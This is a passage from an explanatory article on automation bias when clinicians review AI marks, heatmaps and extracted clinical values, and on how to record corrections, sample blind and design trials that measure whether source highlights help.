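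The researchers describe quick agreement as reliance without verification. It could also mean that the box sped up verification by showing physicians where to look. That seems doubtful when the advice was wrong, because about three in four final diagnoses were then wrong too. The experiment had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better or worse than no explanation.

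Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did include that comparison. They randomly assigned 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without heatmaps on the chest radiograph. Participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three causes was, namely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Everyone first assessed two cases without AI, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. Of the six cases with AI predictions, three used a standard model and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

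| Change in accuracy from working alone | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that people lost to the biased model, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit. A benefit at the top of that range would have reversed nearly two thirds of the damage, so heatmaps may still be useful, but the trial shows that a hospital can't count on them to protect clinicians from a biased model.

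A smaller experiment with specialists found the opposite. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers, led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale of suspicion. When radiologists saw the AI's advice before making their own reading, they followed the altered recommendations 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they saw the advice afterwards, they changed a correct reading to match it in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

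This effect is much larger than in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, but the heatmap session always came last, so the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice. They may have become more confident in their own readings or more suspicious of the AI. The altered recommendations may also have been easier to spot than genuine model errors. If the researchers kept the original heatmaps, these would sometimes have conflicted with the altered recommendations in a way that wouldn't happen with a genuine error. Jabbour and colleagues' trial is stronger evidence because it had randomised groups and 457 participants, though few of them would have had a breast radiologist's training in reading images.

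Other results are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, includes 13 studies of whether explanations changed clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. In an experiment summarised in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps, but the further gain was not significant.

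Combining an image mark with text may work better. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students on chest radiographs. Written explanations alone led to over-reliance, while a written explanation with a heatmap was the most useful format. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians made the most false diagnoses when wrong AI advice came with a heatmap. But even with a box and a written report, the format they rated best, wrong advice led to false diagnoses 32% of the time and partly false ones another 20%. Each physician saw only one wrong diagnosis per format, so the ranking may partly reflect the difficulty of individual images.

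A poor highlight can also make clinicians reject good advice. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant tumour that the AI identified correctly but all eight readers first called benign. Seven of the eight thought the heatmap focused on the wrong area, and seven kept their wrong diagnosis. Although this is a single case, chosen because it was controversial, it resembles the invented patient's, where the 50% was correct but the highlight was on the narrowed artery.

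### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Breast radiologists have worked with software marks for much longer than reviewers of extracted data have. *Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on an image. Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American hospitals widely adopted CAD for mammograms and were paid for using it. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the benefit that people had assumed.

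Part of the problem may have been how readers responded when the software marked nothing. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, summarise an early experiment by Alberdi and colleagues on cancers that CAD had missed. Readers with CAD recognised cancer in 21% of these cases, and readers without it in 46%. The two groups were different people, so differences in skill may explain some of the gap.

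In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) avoided that weakness by having the same ten British screening readers assess 60 mammograms twice, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% to 39%. Practice doesn't explain the drop, because it should have improved the second reading.

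The same readers correctly dismissed more of the AI's false alarms. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the AI had wrongly marked, the median share that they correctly judged to be cancer-free rose from 21% to 39%. The marks gave them something to examine and dismiss, though having seen the images before may also have helped.

Eye tracking offers a partial explanation. When readers missed cancers, their eyes came to rest on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But the difference amounts to less than one point over 25 seconds, the reading time given in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* for cases without any AI marks. Readers may also have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed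 it because the AI had not marked it.

Other eye-tracking studies have had mixed results on whether marks narrow the search. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*). With AI, the radiologists looked longer at the cancers (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) but covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%). They were also better overall at telling cancers from healthy breasts. Concentrating on marked areas is efficient when the AI is right, which it usually is.

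In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest radiographs with and without boxes. When a box correctly marked a lesion, they found it 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at more of the lungs. However, they always read the images with boxes first, so familiarity may have shortened the later readings without boxes.

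The averages hide differences between individual radiologists. In Matsumoto and colleagues' study, twelve radiographs had a lesion but no box. One radiologist identified eight of these lesions when reading without boxes but only two in the session with boxes. The other two radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes. The first radiologist was also the fastest, with a median of about five seconds per image, and gave answers that matched the presence or absence of a box in 95% of all cases.

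Bernstein and colleagues' own experiment seems at first to show that boxes reduce this danger. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest radiographs in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Five of the six remained in the analysis. The AI results were fake, and 12 of them were wrong. In some sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the hospital would keep the AI's result on file, and in another that it would not.

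| Session | Missed cancers when the AI result was wrongly "normal" | False alarms when the AI result was wrongly "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The drop from 33.0% to 20.7% was statistically significant, but the software drew boxes only on images it called abnormal. The four cancers it missed had no box in any session, so the radiologists cannot have caught them by checking a box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved effort that radiologists could then put into images without them. Practice may also explain the drop, because the session with boxes always came last. With five radiologists and four cancers, there were only 20 decisions about missed cancers per session, and the improvement amounts to two or three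 of them. For false alarms, where the box did mark the AI's mistake, boxes made no statistically significant difference.

The rise in errors after wrong AI results is much larger and more convincing. Bernstein and colleagues also found fewer false alarms when radiologists believed the AI's result would not be kept in the file. This could matter for extraction software that logs every rejected value, because reviewers may hesitate to disagree with the AI if doing so could later be held against them.

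### Applying the image studies to extracted values

The results on unmarked cancers apply best to source highlighting in clinical documents. A reviewer who sees no highlight on a page may assume it contains nothing relevant, just as a radiologist may assume that an unmarked breast is healthy. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, participants found fewer unmarked concepts in clinical notes after software had marked the others. The size of the effect will differ because a missed line of text is obvious to anyone who reads it, while even a careful expert may overlook a faint tumour.

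Suggested answers probably also sway reviewers of extracted data, even when nothing is highlighted. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested category of suspicion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers. A category already filled in on a form is much like an extracted value. But experts can disagree about how suspicious a mammogram looks, whereas a reviewer can often check an extracted value by reading the right page.

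*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) found a more favourable result in a task closer to extraction. Radiologists described bedside chest radiographs in free text, on a structured form, or on a structured form prefilled by AI. They were more accurate with the AI's entries, and novices reached the level of more experienced readers. Six of the eight readers reported low trust in the AI, which may have kept them checking its entries. Checking required them to interpret an image, so the result provides little evidence of how quickly someone could compare a form with a written report.

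The exact error rates from diagnostic studies probably don't apply to checking extracted values, partly because the correct answer on an image is less certain. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) compared an image collection's original labels with independent radiologists' labels. Changing the labels of five images reclassified 101 decisions from over-reliance to appropriate agreement with the AI, and 51 from appropriate agreement to over-reliance. Clinicians can also disagree about extracted values, but they rarely disagree about whether a printed number is 35% or 50%.

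The failures of heatmaps mostly concern diagnosis. They are a reason not to replace a box around a printed value with a heatmap, but they aren't evidence against the box itself. A model that reads scanned pages as images could produce a heatmap, but if it highlighted half of a faxed page, the reviewer would have to search for the number again. The reviewer might also think the heatmap shows how the model reached the value, whereas a box is only meant to mark where the value is.

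Some data fields fall between reading and diagnosis. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied software that assigns tumour stages from scans. One type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions but not the logic that turned them into a stage. Reviewers of extracted data would have the same difficulty if a system inferred the stage from several findings in the text. With only the findings highlighted, they would have to apply the staging rules themselves, so the display would also need to show which rule the system used. If a pathologist has written the stage in the report, one box around it is enough to check the transcription.

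For the invented patient, software might measure the ejection fraction from the September ultrasound images and enter 35%, while the written report gives 50%. An outline of the ventricle would help only a reviewer who can interpret it. The screen should label the 35% as a software measurement and show the report's 50% beside it, so that a reviewer without echocardiography training can see the conflict and ask a cardiologist to resolve it.

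## Recording corrections so that they improve the extraction system

A cardiologist who changes the invented patient's ejection fraction from 35% to 50% corrects only that value. The extraction system will probably make the same mistake with the next patient whose clinic letter contains an outdated copied line, unless its developers find out what went wrong. How much they can find out depends on what people can send back through the review screen.

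### What a reviewer can send back

The simplest way for a reviewer to give feedback is to accept or reject a value. This takes one click, but developers can't tell from a rejection alone what the right value was, or whether the reviewer objected to the value or to its highlight. A reviewer can also enter the correct value, mark a better span of source text or give a reason.

In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists wanted to mark the output of chest X-ray software as right or wrong, show where an error was, and have the option to add a short comment. AI experts thought right-or-wrong marks were not enough and also wanted to know the type of error and its context. But they warned that doctors would give feedback only if it took almost no effort. One expert objected to even a single extra click in a task that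 doctors repeat 100 times.

Software can ease this conflict by recording all the information it already has, so that the reviewer enters only what has changed. It can also offer a short menu of reasons for the correction, such as "out of date", "about something else" or "not stated in the record".

Correcting a span should be a separate action from correcting a value. *RESIN-EDITOR* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for events extracted from news articles. Its users can replace a wrong source passage, or resize a box on an image, without changing the extracted item. The new span may not have to be exact. *Is Boundary Annotation Necessary?* reports that people annotating clinical text worked faster and agreed more when they did not have to decide where each term began and ended, although one annotator was quicker with the traditional method. A reviewer could therefore click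 on a sentence and let the software find the number in it.

### Wrong value or wrong highlight

A compact correction record could look like this for two of the errors that the invented patient's record might produce.

| Item recorded | Wrong value | Right value, wrong span |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Current ejection fraction | Current ejection fraction |
| Model's value | 35% | 50% |
| Model's span | "ejection fraction 35%", letter of October 2026 | "50% narrowing of the circumflex artery", letter of October 2026 |
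| Reviewer's value | 50% | 50% |
| Reviewer's span | "ejection fraction 50%", report of September 2026 | "ejection fraction 50%", report of September 2026 |
| Reason | Out of date | About something else |
| What the reviewer did | Opened the span, changed value and span | Opened the span, changed the span only |
| Versions | Model, prompt and field definition | Model, prompt and field definition |
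| Reviewer and time | Name, date and time | Name, date and time |

The reviewer supplies only the value, the span and the reason, and the software fills in the rest.

These two errors need different repairs. In the first, the extraction failed. If the September report never reached the model, developers have to fix the step that selects documents. If the model had the report but used the newer letter instead, they could instruct it to compare the dates of the measurements. In the second, the extraction was right and the highlight was wrong, so only the step that finds spans needs repair. For example, developers could require the words "ejection fraction" to appear near the number.

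A simpler log would hide this difference. If it stored only acceptances and rejections, a reviewer who rejected the second result because of its highlight would seem to have rejected the 50%, and training on that record would make the model less likely to give a correct answer. If it stored only final values, the second result would look accepted, and the bad highlight would go unrecorded.

The reason given for a correction should describe the patient's record, not the model. A reviewer can tell that a value of 35% is out of date, but not why the model chose it.

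### Libretto: turning clinical knowledge into instructions

The most direct way to use a correction is to rewrite the model's instructions. Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026), in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, studied how well clinical researchers could do this themselves. They spent eight months designing a tool called Libretto with seven cancer research teams at two academic institutions, working directly with seven doctors and two clinical data analysts. Most of the teams' datasets covered 1,000 to 10,000 patients, with up to 500 notes per patient.

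The teams spent about five months commenting on mock-ups and early versions, and some then used a stable version for about three months. From the first mock-ups, they wanted the tool to highlight the phrases that led to each extracted value. In the finished tool, clicking an extraction opens its source note, which one doctor said "makes it easy to verify". Users can approve or reject each extraction or comment on it in their own words. They can use these verdicts to filter the exported data or to measure how accurate a set of instructions is, but they revise the instructions separately.

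That job proved difficult. Libretto is built on LangExtract, so its instructions consist of a prompt, a description of the fields, and worked examples. Several users found the last two confusing and avoided editing them. One changed the prompt, then realised that the field description and examples had not changed with it. That user and others came to rely on a button that uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to write or revise all three parts from a plain request. The result sometimes worked the first time, but in another case it led to more than 300 extractions for a single patient, most of them redundant.

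The teams ran into barriers in 12 of the 14 extraction tasks they attempted. Sivaraman and colleagues list 17 barriers. New instructions dealt with only five of them, one imperfectly. Four needed manual workarounds, such as removing duplicates afterwards, and six remained unsolved. The teams handled the other two by choosing patients more narrowly and by checking whether the records contained enough information for the analysis.

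Cancer stage was among the hardest items to extract, although one doctor had expected it to be fairly easy because "I know where to look". Different specialists describe the stage differently, and it can change over time. Another doctor found two conflicting stages in one pathology report and knew to trust the diagnostic section over the clinical history. But an instruction to use only the diagnostic section would sometimes fail, because reports don't all have the same sections. A cardiologist who trusts an echocardiogram report with a date on it over a line in a letter would have the same trouble writing a rule that covers every document.

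Some of the unsolved barriers arose because the software read the notes in pieces and extracted values from each piece independently. A doctor may have to compare a biopsy, a scan and a clinic note to establish when a cancer came back. Finding the most recent ejection fraction also requires comparing documents. If the model receives only the October letter, rewording the instructions cannot make it use a more recent report.

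Sivaraman and colleagues saw no hallucinations in any of the projects, but they did not measure accuracy with blinded annotation. Users judged the output by spot checks. One doctor described checking five results at a time, adjusting the prompt until they looked right, and then running 100. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it can't show how accurate the final prompt is, because the doctor adjusted it to fit the cases already checked. A stronger model than GPT-5 mini might follow complicated instructions better.

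### Repairs outside the prompt

Some errors come from the design of the form the model fills in. Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Registrar*, extracted cancer data from pathology reports at a hospital in Taiwan and sorted the errors in the nine weakest fields by the repair they needed. In four fields, the main problem was varied wording, which a glossary or extra rules could fix. In three, it was the form's design. For HER2, a protein that helps determine breast cancer treatment, the form had slots for a score, a percentage and a positive or negative result. The percentage has no clinical meaning for HER2, and the extra slots made the model more likely to invent values. Unless the correction record includes the version of the field definition, reviewers could correct hundreds of HER2 entries without anyone noticing that the form was at fault. Chow and colleagues plan to remove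 the extra slots but have not yet tested the change.

A correction can also fix one case without changing the system. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes software that checks whether patients qualify for a cancer trial. If information is missing, the software emails the investigator, extracts the missing facts from the reply and classifies the patient again. In a test, replies settled four of six unclear cases, but they did not change how the software handles later ones.

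Kern also found a fault that affected many cases at once. In one batch of 30 invented patients, the software's classifications differed from the answer key for more than half. Its rules accepted "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer", and a single change to the rules fixed this. The revised software classified all 90 test cases correctly, but those 90 included the batch that had revealed the fault, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would classify new patients.

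### Training on the words that people mark

Developers can also use corrections to retrain the model. *An Interactive Tool for Natural Language Processing on Clinical Text* (Trivedi, Hwa and colleagues, 2017) describes a system built for this, later known as NLPReViz, which predates current language models. It filled in 14 yes-or-no fields from colonoscopy reports, such as whether the doctor had taken a biopsy. A separate simple classifier for each field learned which words indicated yes or no, and the screen highlighted those words in the report.

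A clinician could change an answer or mark the words that supported it. To give feedback on many reports at once, they could search for a phrase such as "hot biopsy", see every sentence that contained it, and label all the matching reports together. Before retraining, the software listed the feedback and flagged possible contradictions. After retraining, it showed which answers had changed. Current extraction tools could also show which answers a new instruction changes, because an instruction that corrects one patient's ejection fraction may make another's wrong.

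Nine physicians used the NLPReViz tool to revise models for two fields, starting with as few as 10 labelled documents. For the field recording whether a report mentioned the appendiceal orifice, a landmark in the bowel, F1 improved by 13% to 30% and ended between 0.78 and 0.91. For the biopsy field, the change in F1 ranged from a 1.5% decline to a 12% improvement, so expert feedback did not always improve the model.

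The words that a person marks to justify a label are called a *rationale*. One established way to train on rationales is to make a second copy of each document without the marked words. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for the correct label on document *x*, and *s*(*x* \ *r*) its score after the software removes the rationale *r*. Training then aims for

*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* \ *r*) ≥ *m*

where *m* is a chosen margin above zero. The model should become less confident when the evidence is gone. For the September report, its score for 50% should fall when the software deletes "ejection fraction 50%". This resembles the deletion tests for faithfulness, but here the result changes the model instead of only testing it.

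Developers can instead train a language model to write out the evidence before each answer. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this training on medical coding, the task of assigning standard diagnosis codes to clinical notes. They trained a small model, Llama3-8B, on the same 248 documents with and without evidence, then added a large library of short spans paired with codes.

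| Training material | F1 |
|---|---|
| 248 documents with codes only | 36.8 |
| The same documents with evidence spans | 43.9 |
| Plus a library of short spans | 48.9 |
| Plus synthetic spans for rare codes | 53.7 |
| Plus replacements for rejected spans, written with the reasons for rejection | 57.2 |

The second row is the most relevant to source highlighting, because marking the evidence raised F1 by 7.1 points without adding documents. By comparison, a model trained on about 120,000 documents with codes but no evidence scored 47.0. The last row suggests that rejected spans and reasons are also worth keeping, but that step both removed bad spans and used the reasons, so the gain may not be due to the reasons alone.

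Experts had marked the evidence in one of the two document collections, and a language model marked it in the other. Models also wrote and rejected the synthetic spans. None of this material came from clinicians correcting a working system, so the study shows that span-level information can be valuable for training, but it does not measure how much a hospital would gain from its reviewers' corrections.

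Even the fully trained model often highlighted different text from the experts. About 99% of its evidence appeared word for word in the notes, but only 54% of the experts' spans closely matched one of the model's, meaning that the two spans shared more than half of their combined words. Some of the model's unmatched highlights may have been equally good evidence from elsewhere in the note.

### An unedited value is not a confirmed one

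Training a model on reviewers' decisions can also reinforce its mistakes. *Natural language processing data services for healthcare providers* describes MedCATtrainer, in which clinicians mark a detected medical concept as correct or incorrect, or offer an alternative. The model learns as they work and flags similar concepts in later documents. This saves effort when the clinicians are right, but if they overlook an error, the model may repeat it in later documents and make it look familiar to them.

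The risk is greater if the system treats every unchanged value as correct. Suppose a system extracts 1,000 values, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers open half of the values, chosen without regard to errors, and correct 60% of the wrong ones they see, for a total of 15 corrections. A developer who counts only corrections would conclude that 1.5% of the values were wrong, when the true figure is 5%. If the developer also trained the model on the 985 unchanged values as correct, 35 of them would train it to repeat errors.

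The correction record should therefore distinguish between values that nobody opened, values that a reviewer opened but did not change, and values that a reviewer explicitly confirmed. In this example, counting only the 500 opened values gives an error rate of 3%, which is closer to the true rate but still too low because reviewers missed some errors. Reviewing only the fields that seem likely to be wrong would instead make the estimated error rate too high.

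A model's suggestions influence people even when they explicitly confirm a value. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people recruited online to label quotes from community conversations, many of them about vaccination during the pandemic. Some worked alone and others saw labels suggested by a language model. Five people labelled each quote, and the researchers kept the labels that at least three of them chose.

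GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, but people's labels had moved towards them. When the screen highlighted the suggested labels in advance, all five people chose 38% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8% when they saw no suggestions. People were more confident with suggestions but no faster.

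The suggestions also made a rare motive look common. People found 19 quotes about basing vaccine decisions on data when they had suggestions, and four when they didn't.

These labels required interpretation, and the people were not experts. A cardiologist deciding whether a report contains 35% or 50% is much less likely to be swayed. The highlighting was also on the answer options, not on a source passage. But cancer registries and research databases also have fields that require interpretation, such as why a doctor chose a treatment. Levy and colleagues' participants also overlooked more unmarked concepts after software had marked others.

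Other evidence from clinical text is more favourable. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* describes people marking names and other identifying details in 2,100 pathology reports. They worked faster when a computer had marked the text first, with little difference in quality. According to the paper, pre-marked text could still reduce quality with a different tool. The result also may not apply to checking clinical values, because a name is easier to recognise than an outdated measurement.

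### A sample that people review blind

A hospital can check how much the model has influenced its reviewers by having people fill in a random sample of fields without seeing the model's values or highlights. Chow and colleagues tried this in their pathology study. Two pathologists annotated all 893 reports by editing the model's draft, and also annotated 196 of them without a draft. The researchers compared the pathologists' agreement with and without drafts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The average difference was only 0.015, and 72 of the 93 comparisons showed no change. They concluded that the drafts did not systematically bias the pathologists.

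This is reassuring, but it tests whether the pathologists agreed with each other, not whether they moved towards the model. Suppose both would find the right value on their own, but both accept the model's wrong value when they see it. Their agreement would be perfect either way. A more direct test compares how often reviewers depart from the model's value:

P(reviewer differs from model | blind) − P(reviewer differs from model | saw the model's value)

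If reviewers differ from the model on 7% of values when they work blind and on 3% when they see its output, part of that four-percentage-point gap may be errors that reviewers accepted because the model suggested them. The rest may be mistakes that reviewers make when working blind and that the model's output would have helped them avoid.

Someone therefore has to settle the disagreements. *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* shows that blind labels can be wrong, although it concerns research papers, not patient records. Graduate students' labels for details of brain scans were 94.2% accurate, slightly below the language model's 95.6%. Further human review raised the labels' accuracy to 99.6%, and the researchers found the remaining errors by checking where the labels and the model disagreed. Checking only disagreements misses any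 errors that the labels and the model share.

The person or second model that settles a disagreement should see both values and their evidence without knowing which value came from the extraction model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges on company data that people had already labelled. Showing the judges an earlier wrong label prevented 48% of the corrections they would otherwise have made and turned about 10% of their correct judgements into wrong ones.

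A blind sample takes time because reviewers have to search for every value. At 125 seconds per value, the time used earlier for finding and reading an echocardiogram report, 200 values would take about seven hours. If 10 of them were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 9%. Because errors tend to cluster, sampling a few fields from many patients is better than sampling many fields from a few. The sample should also include fields that the model left blank.

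Developers can use corrections from everyday review to improve prompts, examples and training data. They should keep the blind sample out of all three and draw a new one after each major revision, because a sample that has guided several rounds of changes no longer gives an independent measure of accuracy.

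## Testing a highlight display before and after deployment

A blind sample shows how accurate the extracted data are, but not whether the highlights made them more accurate. To find that out, a hospital has to compare reviewers who have highlights with reviewers who don't. It also has to keep measuring after launch, because reviewers may check less carefully once they get used to the tool.

Duke University's health system in North Carolina has published a randomised trial and eleven months of usage records for Scout, a tool that answers questions about one patient's record and can fill in a template with many fields. Scout attaches a citation to each claim, and selecting a citation opens an *evidence card* with the original data or the relevant text from the note. Scout records each item it retrieves during its search, so the cards are better evidence of what it used than passages matched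 to the answer afterwards would be.

### Scout against the record alone

Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, recruited 20 doctors, nurses and other clinical staff from seven specialties. Each completed the same kind of task for ten patients they did not know, for a total of 200 cases. Many of the tasks resembled data extraction. The cancer template required the tumour type, stage and dates of past treatments, and the transplant template required the date of the latest echocardiogram. Half the participants used Scout for the first five patients and the ordinary record system for the other five, and the rest did the reverse.

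The average time per case was 9.67 minutes with the record alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, a reduction of 37.6% (95% confidence interval 31.1% to 43.5%). The Scout time includes writing the request and waiting for the answer. Perceived workload fell from 32.8 to 24.1 on a scale from 0 to 100. Senior physicians then scored the finished work from 0 to 10 without knowing who had used Scout.

| Quality measure | Average difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
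|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

The researchers had decided in advance to call Scout *non-inferior* (not unacceptably worse) if the whole interval lay above −0.5, which it did for all three measures. However, participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident about information they have found themselves.

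This is good evidence that Scout saves time on such tasks. Participants timed themselves with a stopwatch and knew which method they were using, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The quality result is weaker evidence about rare errors. If Scout had caused a serious mistake in two of its 100 cases, and each mistake had lowered that case's score by seven points, the average score would have fallen by only 0.14.

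The trial also can't show whether the citations helped. Scout searches the record, drafts the answer and displays the sources, and the comparison group had none of these. The search and the draft alone could account for all the time saved, and the citations may have added time if people stopped to read them. Participants were told to verify their work in Scout or in the record, but the stopwatch measured only total time. A third group given Scout's answers without citations would have separated these effects.

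### The pilot and its automated judge

While the trial was running, Duke gave Scout to 213 other staff, who submitted 6,641 requests by the end of 2025. They rated only 4.2% of the answers, and 62.5% of those ratings were positive. With so few ratings, Duke needed another way to monitor quality, so it tested a language model, GPT-4.1, as an automated judge.

The judge split Scout's output for the trial's 70 patient cases into individual claims and compared each one with the patient's chart. It classified 27 claims as hallucinations, meaning the chart did not support them, and 24 as inaccuracies, meaning the chart contradicted them. The researchers then checked every claim in five of the outputs by hand.

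| Judge's verdict | Claims | Supported by the chart on manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 170 | 170 |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 17 | 11 |

Most of the flagged claims were therefore false alarms. In several cases, Scout cited the right passage and the judge failed to recognise it. Of the six claims that the researchers also classed as unsupported, two were true but lacked a proper citation. One of the main faults among the six was outdated information that a more recent document contradicted, as with the invented patient's 35%.

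A judge like this is still useful for screening, because a person can review 17 claims instead of 187. It caught all six unsupported claims, but six is a small sample. A judge that misses 39% of such claims would still catch all six about 5% of the time.

False alarms may also have inflated the error rates reported by other hospitals. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary for ChatEHR, a similar tool at Stanford. Duke's team took its judging prompts from that work. If Stanford's judge made as many false alarms as Duke's, ChatEHR's true error rates would be much lower than these estimates.

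### What current trials measure

Other trials of chart-summary tools mostly measure workload and time. UCLA's trial registration, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes a 90-day trial that assigns 284 outpatient clinicians to an AI summary tool or their usual routine. The main outcome is how demanding they say their work is, and exploratory outcomes include time in the record system, usability and patient experience. UNC's registration, *AI Tool to Reduce Clinician Documentation Burden (Evidently)*, describes an eight-week trial with a planned 150 specialists and similar outcomes. Neither registration lists an outcome for whether clinicians accept errors or open sources.

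Workload is worth measuring, but clinicians' impressions are a poor guide to other outcomes, such as time saved. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, 87.5% of physicians said the summaries would make them faster, but the experiment found no significant time saving. Some physicians ignored a summary altogether after noticing what seemed to be a minor inaccuracy.

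NYU Langone Health in New York linked every fact in its AI-written summaries to the original note because a study had found errors in them. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes the study, which covered 100 hospital admissions. Residents edited AI-written summaries less than physician-written ones, but attending physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. The hospital plans a randomised trial comparing note quality and time between clinicians with and without the tool. If the clinicians without the tool also have no AI summaries, this trial will have the same limitation as Scout's.

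### A trial that could isolate the highlight

A better trial would have three conditions: the record alone, extracted values without highlights, and the same values with highlights. All participants could open the full record. Comparing the last two conditions would measure the effect of highlighting, and comparing them with the first would show whether extraction helps at all.

No participant should see the same patient twice, because people find information faster in a record they have already read. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) shows how to arrange this. For each clinical scenario, 15 readers shared 45 cases. Each reader assessed nine cases, three under each condition. Three different readers assessed each case, one under each condition, so easy cases could not favour one condition.

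Researchers would also have to know where the errors are. They could *seed* the test with a set number of wrong values, preferably real extraction mistakes, since invented ones may be too obvious. Experts would decide the right values before the trial and judge whether each span supports its value. As Chanda and colleagues suggest for medical advice, the test should pair right and wrong values with different kinds of evidence.

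| Extracted value | Span shown in the highlight condition | What the reviewer should do | Failure to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Supports the value | Accept it | Rejected correct value |
| Right | Is about something else | Find the evidence, then accept it | Rejected correct value |
| Wrong | Contradicts the value | Correct it | Accepted error |
| Wrong | Seems to support the value | Correct it | Accepted error |
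| Missing | None | Add it | Missed omission |

The researchers should report results separately for each type of error, because a single average depends on the mixture of errors they chose. Suppose reviewers without highlights accept 30% of wrong values. With highlights, they accept 10% of wrong values when the highlighted text contradicts them and 40% when it seems to support them. If 80% of the seeded errors have contradicting highlights, highlighting appears to cut the share of errors accepted from 30% to 16%. If only 20% do, highlighting appears to raise it to 34%, even though reviewers accept the same share of each type of error in both trials.

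The software should record the time spent on each value, whether the reviewer opened the source, and what the reviewer did next. Researchers could then distinguish a reviewer who never saw the evidence from one who read it and was misled. Bedi and colleagues did not log whether clinicians accepted or rejected each of CARE's flags. Researchers should also report review time separately, because reviewers could be faster either because checking is easier or because they check less.

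### Rare errors and the size of the trial

Every case in the Scout trial produced a completion time, so 20 participants were enough to measure speed. But measuring how often reviewers accept errors requires wrong values, and an accurate system produces few of them.

Suppose the researchers expect reviewers to accept 30% of wrong values without highlights and 20% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong values needed in each group is approximately

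*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*n* = 7.84 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 291

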